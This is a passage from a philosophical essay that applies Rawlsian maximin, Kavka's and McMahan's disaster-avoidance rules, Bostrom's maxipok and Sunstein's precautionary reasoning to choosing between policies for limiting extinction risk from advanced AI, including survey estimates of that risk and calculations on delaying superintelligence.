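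If protection from extinction falls under this principle, it ranks above liberty, so the priority of liberty does not forbid a government from imposing a restriction needed to provide that protection.

A catastrophe clearly falls under the principle, but it is less clear whether a *risk* of catastrophe does. A society can give everyone enough food but cannot remove every risk to life. If every such risk counted as an unmet need, the government would have to remove them all before it protected freedom of speech, so it would never protect freedom of speech. The principle can therefore require only an adequate level of safety, much as Taylor's argument requires a basic minimum of physical security.

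An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, that is a chance of about one in 2,500 each year that AI kills any given person in this way. About one American in 8,500 dies on the roads each year. The AI risk is more than three times as high, but people facing a risk of that size can vote, worship and argue perfectly well.

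Some researchers think the danger is much greater. A 10% chance within ten years is about one in a hundred each year, roughly the chance that an American aged sixty will die within the year. Sixty-year-olds can still use their liberties at that level of risk, but Rawls was concerned with citizens' lives as a whole, and anyone who faced it every year for seventy years would have about an even chance of dying from it. At the Metaculus rate, the chance over seventy years would be under 3%. It is easier to argue that a society has failed to meet a basic need at the higher rate than at the Metaculus rate.

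These comparisons leave out the fact that road accidents, unlike extinction, do not kill everyone at once. But the basic-needs principle concerns what each citizen needs, and no citizen loses more of their own life because others die too. The principle therefore supports strong protection against a large and lasting danger, but gives no extra weight to the end of humanity. It also does not justify every effective restriction. If Option 2 could keep people adequately safe, the principle would give the government no reason to impose Option 3.

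### Whether the danger from AI is a general fact

The parties can use any general information that is, in Rawls's words, "well established and not controversial". They cannot use religious doctrines or elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. The veil also hides their own society's technology, so they could not know that companies in their time are building advanced AI. They could still know that people may one day build machines they cannot control, if this is a well-established fact.

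Porter and Gibbons think that the danger of nuclear war and engineered pandemics meets Rawls's requirement. They treat misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, as still open to debate. Their argument needs only some uncontroversial existential risks, so they can leave AI out. Doing so lowers one figure they cite, the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the total existential risk over the next century is about one in six, or about 17%. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that AI accounts for about ten of those seventeen percentage points. Without AI, the total is closer to one in fifteen, which is still high enough for their argument.

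Since then, many people who build AI have said publicly that they are worried. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger, and Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment, then put the chance that AI could kill all humans in the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also reports an estimate of about 50%, with no time frame, from Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

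Some of these warnings are about permanently losing control of AI, which need not mean extinction. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

Surveys give a better idea of opinion across the field, although the largest with published extinction estimates is now three years old. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They put one of their extinction questions to a smaller group, and 1,321 people answered it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.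 They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 3% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
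| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the 2023 question includes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power, while the 2026 survey leaves those out and includes disasters that most people would survive. Sudden extinction would count as a catastrophe in the 2026 survey, so a consistent respondent's probability for sudden extinction cannot be higher than the one they gave for catastrophe.

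Individual estimates vary far more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It adds that people use "doom" for different outcomes, including extinction and permanent disempowerment. Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who go to such events are probably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the 2023 question, but models trained on human writing add little independent evidence.

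Some critics doubt that extinction is a central concern for AI researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which found that existential threats were not their main concern. This is compatible with the 2023 survey, because someone can think there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity and still worry more about harm it is doing now.

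Part of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety. Perhaps more of them would be worried if they knew those ideas better. But people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety, so the finding doesn't show that higher estimates of the risk are right.

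The evidence from 2025 and 2026 makes the danger much harder to dismiss, but it does not make misaligned AI an uncontroversial existential risk. The parties could still use the more modest fact that many competent researchers think AI could cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and that at least half of those who answered the 2023 question put the chance at 5% or more. People can accept that these researchers hold this view without sharing it. For Porter and Gibbons, the parties need not know exactly how likely a catastrophe is, as long as the risk is not negligible. Still, a fact about expert opinion is weaker than what the parties know about nuclear weapons, whose destructive power nobody disputes.

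Rawls's theory also lets people consider AI later. The parties choose only principles. Rawls imagined that delegates would then write a constitution, legislators would pass laws under it, and judges and officials would apply those laws, with each group knowing more about its own society than the one before. The parties could decide when a society may restrict liberty to prevent extinction by thinking only about nuclear war and pandemics. Legislators who knew about AI could then decide whether it was dangerous enough to justify Option 2, and change the law if the evidence changed. Option 3 would require changing the constitution, and citizens could not vote to reverse it if the lower estimates turned out to be right.

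## Ranking the worst outcomes: extinction, despotism and lost liberty

Suppose the parties do count extinction caused by AI as a possible outcome. To apply maximin, they need to know only what each option could lead to and which outcomes are worse than others.

### Maximin applied to the working case

The table below is modeled on Rawls's table of gains and losses, and its column headings are the circumstances nobody can foresee. It assumes that the safety authority in Option 3 could stop every dangerous AI system, that the temporary limits in Option 2 would stop only some of them, and that only the authority could turn into a permanent despotism.

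| | Ordinary regulation would keep AI safe | Temporary limits would keep AI safe, but nothing milder would | Only the authority could keep AI safe | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: equal liberty, ordinary regulation | Survival with every liberty | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| Option 2: temporary, reviewable limits | Survival, with some research given up needlessly | Survival, with some research given up for a time | Extinction | Extinction |
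| Option 3: unelected safety authority | Survival without the vote, or permanent despotism | Survival without the vote, or permanent despotism | Survival without the vote, or permanent despotism | Permanent despotism |

If extinction is worse than permanent despotism, maximin selects Option 3, even if ordinary regulation would almost certainly have been enough. In that case, every citizen loses the vote unnecessarily.

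This result holds only if the authority removes the risk of extinction entirely, no milder measure would do so, and permanent despotism is better than extinction.

| What changes | Worst under Option 1 | Worst under Option 2 | Worst under Option 3 | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Extinction | Extinction | Despotism | Option 3 |
| Despotism is worse than extinction | Extinction | Extinction | Despotism | Option 1 or 2 |
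| Temporary limits also stop every dangerous system | Extinction | Some research given up for a time | Despotism | Option 2 |
| The authority might fail to prevent extinction | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction | Tie |
| Despotism is worse than extinction and could arise under any option | Despotism | Despotism | Despotism | Tie |

If temporary limits would stop every dangerous system, Option 2 is the best choice whether or not despotism is worse than extinction. A supporter of Option 3 therefore has to show both that the authority would work and that a legislature with courts and an expiry date could not stop every dangerous system.

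Despotism might also arise without the authority, because a company or an elected government could use advanced AI to seize power permanently. If extinction is worse than despotism and only the authority can prevent extinction, maximin still selects Option 3. If despotism is worse, all three options have the same worst outcome.

The authority might also govern mildly forever. If the parties were certain it would leave speech and conscience alone, its worst result would be a permanent loss of the vote, which few people would think worse than extinction. But nobody can dismiss the authority, so the parties would have to rely on its good behaviour alone.

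### Whether despotism can be worse than extinction

Philosophers debated a similar comparison during the Cold War, when some opponents of nuclear disarmament said it was better to be killed in a nuclear war than ruled by the Soviet Union, or "better dead than red". In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), the British philosopher Anthony Kenny was willing to believe that someone might prefer this for himself, but he doubted that many people did. The people of Warsaw already lived under the kind of rule that Western Europeans feared. Kenny asked whether anyone could really believe that, in the worst days of martial law, they wanted the West to end their suffering by dropping a nuclear bomb on them.

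In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), the American philosopher Jefferson McMahan thought that personal preference was too narrow a basis for choosing a policy, because each outcome would also affect the rest of the country, people in other countries and later generations. He argued that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet rule for all of them. Most people in the West would probably find life under Soviet rule worth living, as most people already living under it did, but a nuclear war would probably kill them.

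McMahan also replied to people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule. They could still choose death then, whereas a nuclear war would kill people whatever they preferred. Someone who prefers war because they value liberty above all else is therefore taking the choice away from everyone who would rather live.

This answer suits the original position, because the parties don't know whether the citizens they represent would rather die than live under a despot. Preferring survival seems to leave that decision to each citizen. But this holds only if citizens can act on their decision. A regime that watched everyone might stop them, and a parent might go on living in misery only because their children needed them.

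Soviet rule also differs from the outcome in the working case, which is permanent. Communist rule in Poland ended in 1989, and Poles who had survived it got their liberties back. A permanent despotism could also be far crueller. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator whose global regime can never fall. They suggest the resulting society could be anything from the best possible to the worst possible, depending on what the dictator wanted. A dictator who wanted people to suffer could make their lives worse than death.

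That possibility is a problem for anyone who uses maximin to support Option 3, because maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes, not their typical ones. If a sadist could take control of the authority, Option 3's worst outcome is worse than extinction, and Option 3 fails under maximin. A supporter might reply that a sadist could also seize power under Options 1 and 2, but then all three options tie. The supporter might instead say that such a ruler is too unlikely to worry about, but someone who prefers Option 1 could say the same about extinction, and maximin is supposed to work without judgements about probability.

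If the parties leave out the sadist, they can compare a more ordinary despotism with extinction by their effects on citizens' two moral powers. People under an oppressive government can still form convictions in private, treat their neighbours fairly and change their minds about how to live. A child killed by an AI system can do none of this, so the child's position is worse by this measure.

However, far more people might suffer under the despotism. Suppose again that there are six possible generations and disaster strikes in the fourth. If the disaster is extinction, four generations live and one of them dies early. If it is permanent despotism, all six live and three of them are oppressed. A party who does not know which generation it represents therefore has more reason to worry about despotism than a comparison of the two worst positions suggests. This makes no difference under maximin,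 which ranks outcomes by how bad the worst position is, not by how many people are in it.

The parties also can't use McMahan's main reason for ranking nuclear war as the worst outcome. He thought it was of "the utmost moral importance" that future generations exist at all, but the parties represent only people who do live at some time. He also pointed out that the worse war is compared with domination, the more risk of domination one should accept to avoid war. By the same reasoning, parties who don't count people who never come to exist should accept less risk of despotism than McMahan would.

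### When extinction remains possible under every option

Maximin would select Option 3 only if the authority made extinction impossible. The authority would have to find every hidden cluster of chips in every country, keep doing so for as long as people knew how to build AI, and never build a dangerous system itself. Reducing the risk from one in ten to one in a million would not be enough, because extinction would still be the worst outcome under all three options. Maximin would then not favor any of them, even though Option 3 would make people vastly safer.

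Bostrom notes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that when an analysis puts the chance of a disaster very low, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose the authority's engineers calculate that the remaining risk of extinction is one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that they have made a serious error. If the chance of extinction would then be 1%, the total risk is about one in 100,000, or ten thousand times what they calculated.

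Bostrom argues that maximin would have people choose whatever benefits them most on the assumption that extinction is about to happen, rather than leave their options tied. Extinction is always possible because nobody can remove every existential risk. His example is a vacuum phase transition, a change in the physical state of space that could begin in a distant galaxy and destroy the Earth without warning. Maximin therefore implies that everyone should start "partying as if there were no tomorrow", which Bostrom considers implausible.

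Maximin leads to either a tie or Bostrom's party, depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. If every extinction counts as the same outcome, the options tie. If an outcome includes what people's lives were like beforehand, a free year followed by extinction is better than a year under the authority followed by extinction, so maximin selects Option 1. It might even reject ordinary safety regulation, which imposes some burden and does no good in the worst case. This is a poor argument for liberty, because it would still favour Option 1 if Option 2 could reduce the risk of extinction from nine in ten to almost nothing.

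If the parties dismiss an outcome as too improbable to consider, they are using probabilities, at least roughly, and need to explain their threshold. This applies even to a defender of maximin who ignores remote possibilities such as the vacuum phase transition, as most sensible people do. If the parties ignore risks of one in a million, the authority may have reduced the risk of extinction enough for them to ignore it. With a threshold above one in twenty, they could ignore many researchers' estimates for AI and choose Option 1.

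The parties could instead use another rule to break the tie. They might set extinction aside and compare the next-worst outcomes. If only the authority could turn into a permanent despotism, Option 3 would lose. Or they might consider the best outcomes as well as the worst. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) discusses a rule of this kind, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. It scores each option as

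α × (value of its best outcome) + (1 − α) × (value of its worst outcome),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more optimistic choosers. When the worst outcomes are equal, the option with the best possible outcome wins for any α above 0. Here that is Option 1, under which people might survive without giving up any liberty.

Both methods break the tie in favour of liberty, but they share maximin's fault of giving Options 2 and 3 no credit for making extinction less likely. A rule that gave absolute priority to making extinction less likely would have the opposite fault. It would select Option 3 over Option 2 even if doing so reduced the probability of extinction by only one in a trillion, whatever the authority did to people's liberties. Rules that put avoiding the worst outcome first also face formal objections. The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions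 of the precautionary principle contradict other criteria of rational choice, and *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends his results to cases in which people have no definite probabilities.

### Maxipok and its critics

Bostrom's rule, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule, reducing the risk of catastrophe from one in ten to one in a million is a large improvement.

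His case for maxipok depends on how many people might live in the future. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives on average. The parties cannot count people who are never born, so if they adopted maxipok, it would have to be for the sake of the people they do represent.

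Maxipok does not automatically favour Option 3, because Bostrom counts some futures in which people survive as existential catastrophes. One is permanent stagnation, in which humanity never develops its technology as far as it feasibly could. He mentions that a stable global regime might cause this by blocking further technological change. A safety authority that banned advanced AI forever might therefore cause an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, even if it governed kindly. Rawls's parties would probably not call this a catastrophe, because citizens can develop both moral powers without advanced technology, and Rawls's savings principle only requires a generation to maintain just institutions once it has them. But they would agree with Bostrom that permanent despotism is a catastrophe. Under maxipok, they would have to compare the risk of extinction that the authority removes with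 the risk of despotism that it adds.

MacAskill and Assadi object that maxipok ignores lasting harm short of catastrophe. In their example, terrorists armed with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would eliminate that risk, but it would also permanently increase authoritarian control and make society less diverse, which would lower the value of the future by 5% at every later time. Maxipok recommends the world government because a loss of 5% is not a catastrophe.

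They divide the effect of a policy into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid it, with the subscript b for leaving things as they are and x for the policy. The change in expected value is then

(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b).

The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second is the gain or loss from changing the future that follows if there is no catastrophe. If a future without the world government is worth 1, the government gains (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01 by preventing extinction and loses 1 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.05 by making society worse, for a net loss of 0.04. It would do more good than harm if the terrorists had more than a 5% chance of killing everyone.

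Bostrom might reply that he offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so one counterexample does not refute it. He also said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that the future is like this. They expect the arrival of AI as capable as people could make particular laws, values or distributions of power effectively permanent, and many of the results would fall between wonderful and worthless. They suggest delaying such moments, possibly with international limits on computing power, requiring governments to reauthorise major international laws, and preventing any single country or company from dominating. Option 2 resembles the first two suggestions, whereas Option 3 gives all power over AI to one unelected body with no end date.

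MacAskill and Assadi's objection is especially relevant to Rawls. A mild authority that never let anyone vote again would count as an OK outcome under maxipok, but it would permanently violate Rawls's first principle. MacAskill and Assadi would treat that loss as a reduction in the value of the future and weigh it against the reduction in risk. Rawls would not allow a government to deny citizens the vote just because doing so produced more value overall.

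### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), the philosopher Gregory Kavka reworked an argument from 1980 about a similar choice. A superpower can keep enough nuclear weapons to deter its rival or give them all up. Keeping them carries a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, while giving them up carries a greater risk of a lesser one, domination by the rival. For simplicity, Kavka left out other nuclear powers and compared only these two policies.

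Kavka thought that neither maximin nor expected utility handled this choice well. If giving up the weapons would make nuclear war impossible, maximin favours giving them up, even if deterrence would almost certainly keep the peace and disarmament would almost certainly lead to domination. Expected utility takes likelihood into account, but nobody had reliable figures for the probability and badness of each disaster. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, distinguishes between people who have numerical probabilities, people who know only which outcomes are likelier than others, and people who know neither. Kavka wanted a rule for the second group.

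Under Kavka's disaster avoidance principle, a chooser should pick the option that makes disaster least likely. The principle applies only if the chooser can tell which option is more likely to end in disaster. The disasters must also be comparably bad, since otherwise it might be worth accepting a greater chance of one to avoid the other. Finally, the differences between the acceptable outcomes must be small compared with the gap between those outcomes and the disasters. Kavka believed that domination after disarmament was more likely than nuclear war under deterrence, so he concluded that a superpower could, on utilitarian grounds, keep its weapons.

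McMahan reached the opposite conclusion with a slightly different rule. He held that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, as long as the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. Suppose deterrence carries a 10% chance of war and a 2% chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 4% chance of war and a 9% chance of domination. The total chance of disaster is 12% under deterrence and 13% under disarmament, so Kavka's rule favours deterrence. McMahan's rule favours disarmament, because it reduces the chance of war by six percentage points and increases the chance of domination by only seven.

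The two philosophers disagreed more about the facts than about the rules. McMahan thought deterrence had a significant chance of causing a nuclear war within about thirty years. It encouraged each side to build weapons that could be used in a first strike, race for new military technology and hate the other side. It also gave other countries a reason to get nuclear weapons, and a false alarm could start a war. He doubted that disarmament would increase the risk of domination by much more than it reduced the risk of war.

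The length of time considered also matters. Rendall (2022) argues that the low short-run probability of nuclear war is misleading because states cannot maintain deterrence indefinitely. A 1% risk each year adds up to about 63% over a century. In the working case, the authority has no end date, so even a small yearly chance that it becomes a permanent despotism would accumulate. The limits in Option 2 lapse unless the legislature renews them, which gives people regular opportunities to end them if they are being abused.

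Applied to Options 1 and 3, Kavka's rule selects the authority if extinction under ordinary regulation is more likely than permanent despotism under the authority, and ordinary regulation if despotism is more likely. This assumes that the authority would prevent extinction and that only the authority could become despotic. Otherwise, the parties would have to add up the risks of both disasters under each option. In Kavka's nuclear example, the graver disaster was the less likely one, but people disagree about which is more likely with AI. Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely, and the surveys behind the better-known figures included no question about how likely an unelected safety authority would be to turn despotic. Unelected rulers have often abused their power, but no despotism has yet proved permanent. AI might make one permanent by letting a government watch everyone and replace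 the soldiers and officials who could otherwise disobey it.

Kavka's own reasoning about deterrence suggests caution about the authority. He wanted a deterrent that would work even if reckless leaders came to power in a nuclear-armed country, and he recalled how long the Western democracies took to recognise the threat from Hitler. Citizens under the authority might be just as slow to notice that its new members were dangerous, and by then they could not vote them out.

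The authority also fits Kavka's conditions less well than disarmament does. A superpower that disarms risks being dominated, but its citizens don't lose the vote immediately, as they would under Option 3 even if no disaster ever happened. Rawls's parties want to protect equal political liberty as one of the basic liberties, so they could not ignore the difference between a free society and a mild unelected government, though someone who cared only about avoiding disaster might. They would need a stronger reason to choose the authority than a slightly lower chance of disaster.

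McMahan concluded only that disarmament was better than the existing policy, and he allowed that another policy, such as keeping a much smaller nuclear arsenal, might be better than both. Similarly, even if Option 3 is better than Option 1, Option 2 might be better than both. If temporary limits would remove most of the extinction risk, the authority could reduce only what was left. Kavka's rule would then favour Option 3 over Option 2 only if the authority's further reduction in extinction risk was greater than the risk of permanent despotism it added.

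## Testing whether the conditions for maximin hold for AI

Rawls regarded maximin as a rule of thumb for choices with three features:

1. The chooser does not know how probable the outcomes are, or has strong reason to distrust any figures.
2. The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could lead to outcomes one can hardly accept.

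Rawls thought the case for maximin was clearest when a choice had all three features to the highest degree, though in his later work he treated unknown probabilities as the least important of them. He could be confident that the original position had these features because he had designed it that way. The dangers of AI may lack them, so the parties need to check whether the conditions still hold once extinction is a possible outcome.

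### A precautionary principle based on Rawls

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a principle for environmental policy. He argued that a society should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold. His example was a choice between two gambles. In the first, someone will either give you $100 or shoot you. In the second, they will either give you $50 or slap you on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, you should take the second gamble, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. If you knew that the first gamble was almost certain to pay, you might choose differently.

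Gardiner thought climate change met the conditions for maximin. The climate is too complex for anyone to give reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, seemed manageable. He made a similar argument about genetically modified crops. That example now looks dated, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the principle to any new technology.

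He limited the principle to realistic threats, since otherwise people would have to guard against every catastrophe anyone could imagine. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, explains how such a limit could work. A threat must first meet a minimum standard of evidence, however terrible it would be. Once it does, the worse the harm would be, the less additional evidence people need before they act. Hopster thinks the fear that 5G phone networks damage health doesn't meet this standard, because it has no credible scientific basis. There is a stronger case that extinction caused by AI meets it, since many people who build and study these systems take that threat seriously.

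Hopster also adopts the philosopher Daniel Steel's rule of proportion, under which precautions must not be worse than the harm they are meant to prevent and should have as few side effects as possible. This rule favours Option 2 over Option 3 whenever temporary limits would be enough. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's whole approach, arguing that no single rule can capture what it means to be careful. It instead describes various precautionary practices in navigation, and denies that anyone can rank them as stronger or weaker.

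A different Rawlsian argument for precaution starts from the strains of commitment, the test of whether people could keep an agreement even in the worst position under it. *Runaway climate change* (McKinnon 2009) argues that climate catastrophes would put unbearable strains on the people who lived through them. McKinnon considers this argument the more powerful of two Rawlsian arguments for drastic precautions. She thinks deep uncertainty about such catastrophes strengthens the case for preventing them.

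This argument applies less well to sudden extinction, which leaves nobody to feel the strain. Parents who knew that a company was gambling with their children's lives would feel some strain beforehand, and this counts against Option 1. But the argument is stronger when people survive in terrible conditions, as they might under a permanent despotism. The parties would have good reason to refuse Option 3, because they might be unable to keep an agreement to obey rulers whom nobody could ever remove.

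### Sunstein's four objections

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered four objections to Gardiner's use of maximin, with AI as one of his examples. He was writing about Knightian uncertainty, in which people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this situation in 1921 from ordinary risk, such as a bet at roulette.

The mildest objection is that the argument is trivial, because nobody needs a theory to justify paying a dollar to remove a danger of catastrophe. Sunstein agrees that real precautions usually require a larger sacrifice. Eliminating the worst case for every pandemic might require people to stay at home indefinitely, and eliminating it for AI would mean losing "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He thinks the difficult question is whether to follow maximin when the sacrifice is large, and Rawls's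 conditions do not cover such cases.

Economists have also objected that only an infinitely cautious person would use maximin. Suppose one option almost certainly brings great wealth but has one chance in a million of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example depends on knowing the probabilities. Under Knightian uncertainty nobody knows them, so a cautious person is not turning down good odds. He concedes that the objection has some force when people know that the probability of disaster falls within a low range.

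The economist Milton Friedman denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, because people act as if they assigned a probability to every event. On this view, someone who drives because they are afraid of flying reveals roughly how dangerous they think flying is. Sunstein answers that one could also work out probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, even though the dogs may have no idea how dangerous the cars are.

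Sunstein gives most weight to the objection that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%. He accepts this but points out that exotic cases do arise, and he thinks people face some now. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and he doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

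He himself recommends asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much we would give up by following maximin. If one option could yield anywhere from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15, maximin selects the first. That makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial. A society that spends everything on preventing one uncertain catastrophe may also have nothing left for lesser disasters that are almost sure to happen.

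Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when nobody knows the probability of a genuine catastrophe and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. AI is one of his examples. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". Excessive precaution is easier to accept under Option 2, which expires, than under Option 3.

### Whether the probabilities are unknown

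Estimates of the chance that AI will cause extinction range from almost nothing to near certainty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that because the science remains unsettled, the threat could in theory call for precautionary regulation under international law. It notes that opponents of regulation cite the same uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

People can give numerical estimates of the probability without knowing it. The philosopher Jon Elster observed that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer. Forecasts about AI are less remote, and researchers can test today's systems for dangerous behaviour and see how well their safeguards work. But nobody has built a superintelligent system, so there is no record of how often such systems kill people.

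Even a definite probability may come from a doubtful model. Hopster discusses a puzzle about this from the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson. A climate model might give an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to collapse by 2050, but the model could be wrong, and it is not obvious how to combine that doubt with the uncertainty the 18% already expresses. With AI, most of the uncertainty may be about whether the models used to estimate the risk are right.

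This is still not complete ignorance, and a range is sometimes enough to decide on. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. A regulator should adopt it without knowing the exact benefit. Legislators might agree that temporary limits on AI would reduce the risk of extinction by between 2 and 30 percentage points, and that the limits would be about as bad for each citizen as a 1% chance of death. Even without using maximin, they would have good reason to adopt the limits. If the reduction might be close to zero, however, the range would not settle the question.

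The parties know less than legislators do, and Rawls thought it reasonable for them to discount guesses about likelihood. His condition therefore holds fairly well for them, though not completely, since they can know that experts consider the danger real. It may hold less well for a legislature with years of test results from advanced systems. The case for maximin weakens as better evidence arrives.

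While waiting for that evidence, a government can postpone regulation and let companies keep building more powerful systems, or it can make the companies wait while researchers study the danger. Both options give people time to learn, but the first risks a catastrophe before they have learned enough, and the second delays any benefits the systems would have brought.

### How much people would lose by waiting

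Those benefits could be enormous, which makes it hard to claim that people care little about them. Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence contains a simple calculation that shows what could be at stake. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying in any year is about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for about another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

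(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97%.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery for a patient who will soon die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient might reasonably choose the surgery even though it could kill them immediately, because it could also give them many more years.

The 97% figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk was below 33%. The figure also depends on counting every year equally. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, even with a small bonus for winning. He therefore considers models in which each extra year is worth less than the one before.

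More generally, if life after a successful launch is worth V times as much as life without superintelligence, launching has the higher expected value when the risk is below 1 − 1/V. The table gives this threshold for several values of V. Its second row uses the rate of diminishing value from Bostrom's main example and treats the average lifespans as certain.

| Life after a successful launch | Value compared with life without superintelligence | Risk below which launching has the higher expected value |
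|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years, each counting equally | 35 times | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with diminishing value | About 14 times | 93% |
| 60 years, each counting equally | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Slightly better than life without it | 1.05 times | About 5% |
| Barely better than life without it | 1.01 times | About 1% |

The table shows how little a person would have to care about the gains to refuse a small risk on these grounds, although maximin itself does not use this calculation. To refuse a 5% risk, they would have to think that everything superintelligence could do for them would make their life only about 5% better.

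Some people may see a very long life in roughly this way. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which it is bad to die before about seventy but not much better to live far beyond that age. He rejects this view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged eighty and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. These patients valued being alive highly, even in poor health.

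Rawls's parties have a better reason for discounting some of the gains. They want citizens to be able to develop and use their two moral powers over a complete life, and people can do this in eighty years. Living for another thousand years might be wonderful, but citizens don't need it to be free and equal. The parties can't discount a cure for a child with leukaemia on these grounds, because it would give the child the complete life that other citizens already expect.

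Bostrom argues that a society that gave extra weight to the interests of the worst off should usually launch sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose from a dangerous launch and less time to wait for a safer one. This is a problem for anyone who uses Rawls's concern for the least advantaged to argue for restricting AI. Still, the least advantaged would benefit only if they could get the new treatments, and Bostrom acknowledges that the country leading development might benefit more than others.

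### Delay instead of prohibition

The calculation above compares launching now with never launching, but the limits in Option 2 are temporary. In another of Bostrom's models, safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year while people continue to die at the present rate. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk of launching today and r the rate at which the risk falls. The delay that gives people the most years of life on average is

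t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay if the result is negative.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, which makes r about 0.105. The best delay is then a little over nine years, by which time the risk is about 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and if it starts at 10%, there should be no delay. Waiting stops being worthwhile when another year of ordinary deaths would take more life than another year of research would save. At this rate of progress, that happens when the risk falls to about 19%, however much higher it started.

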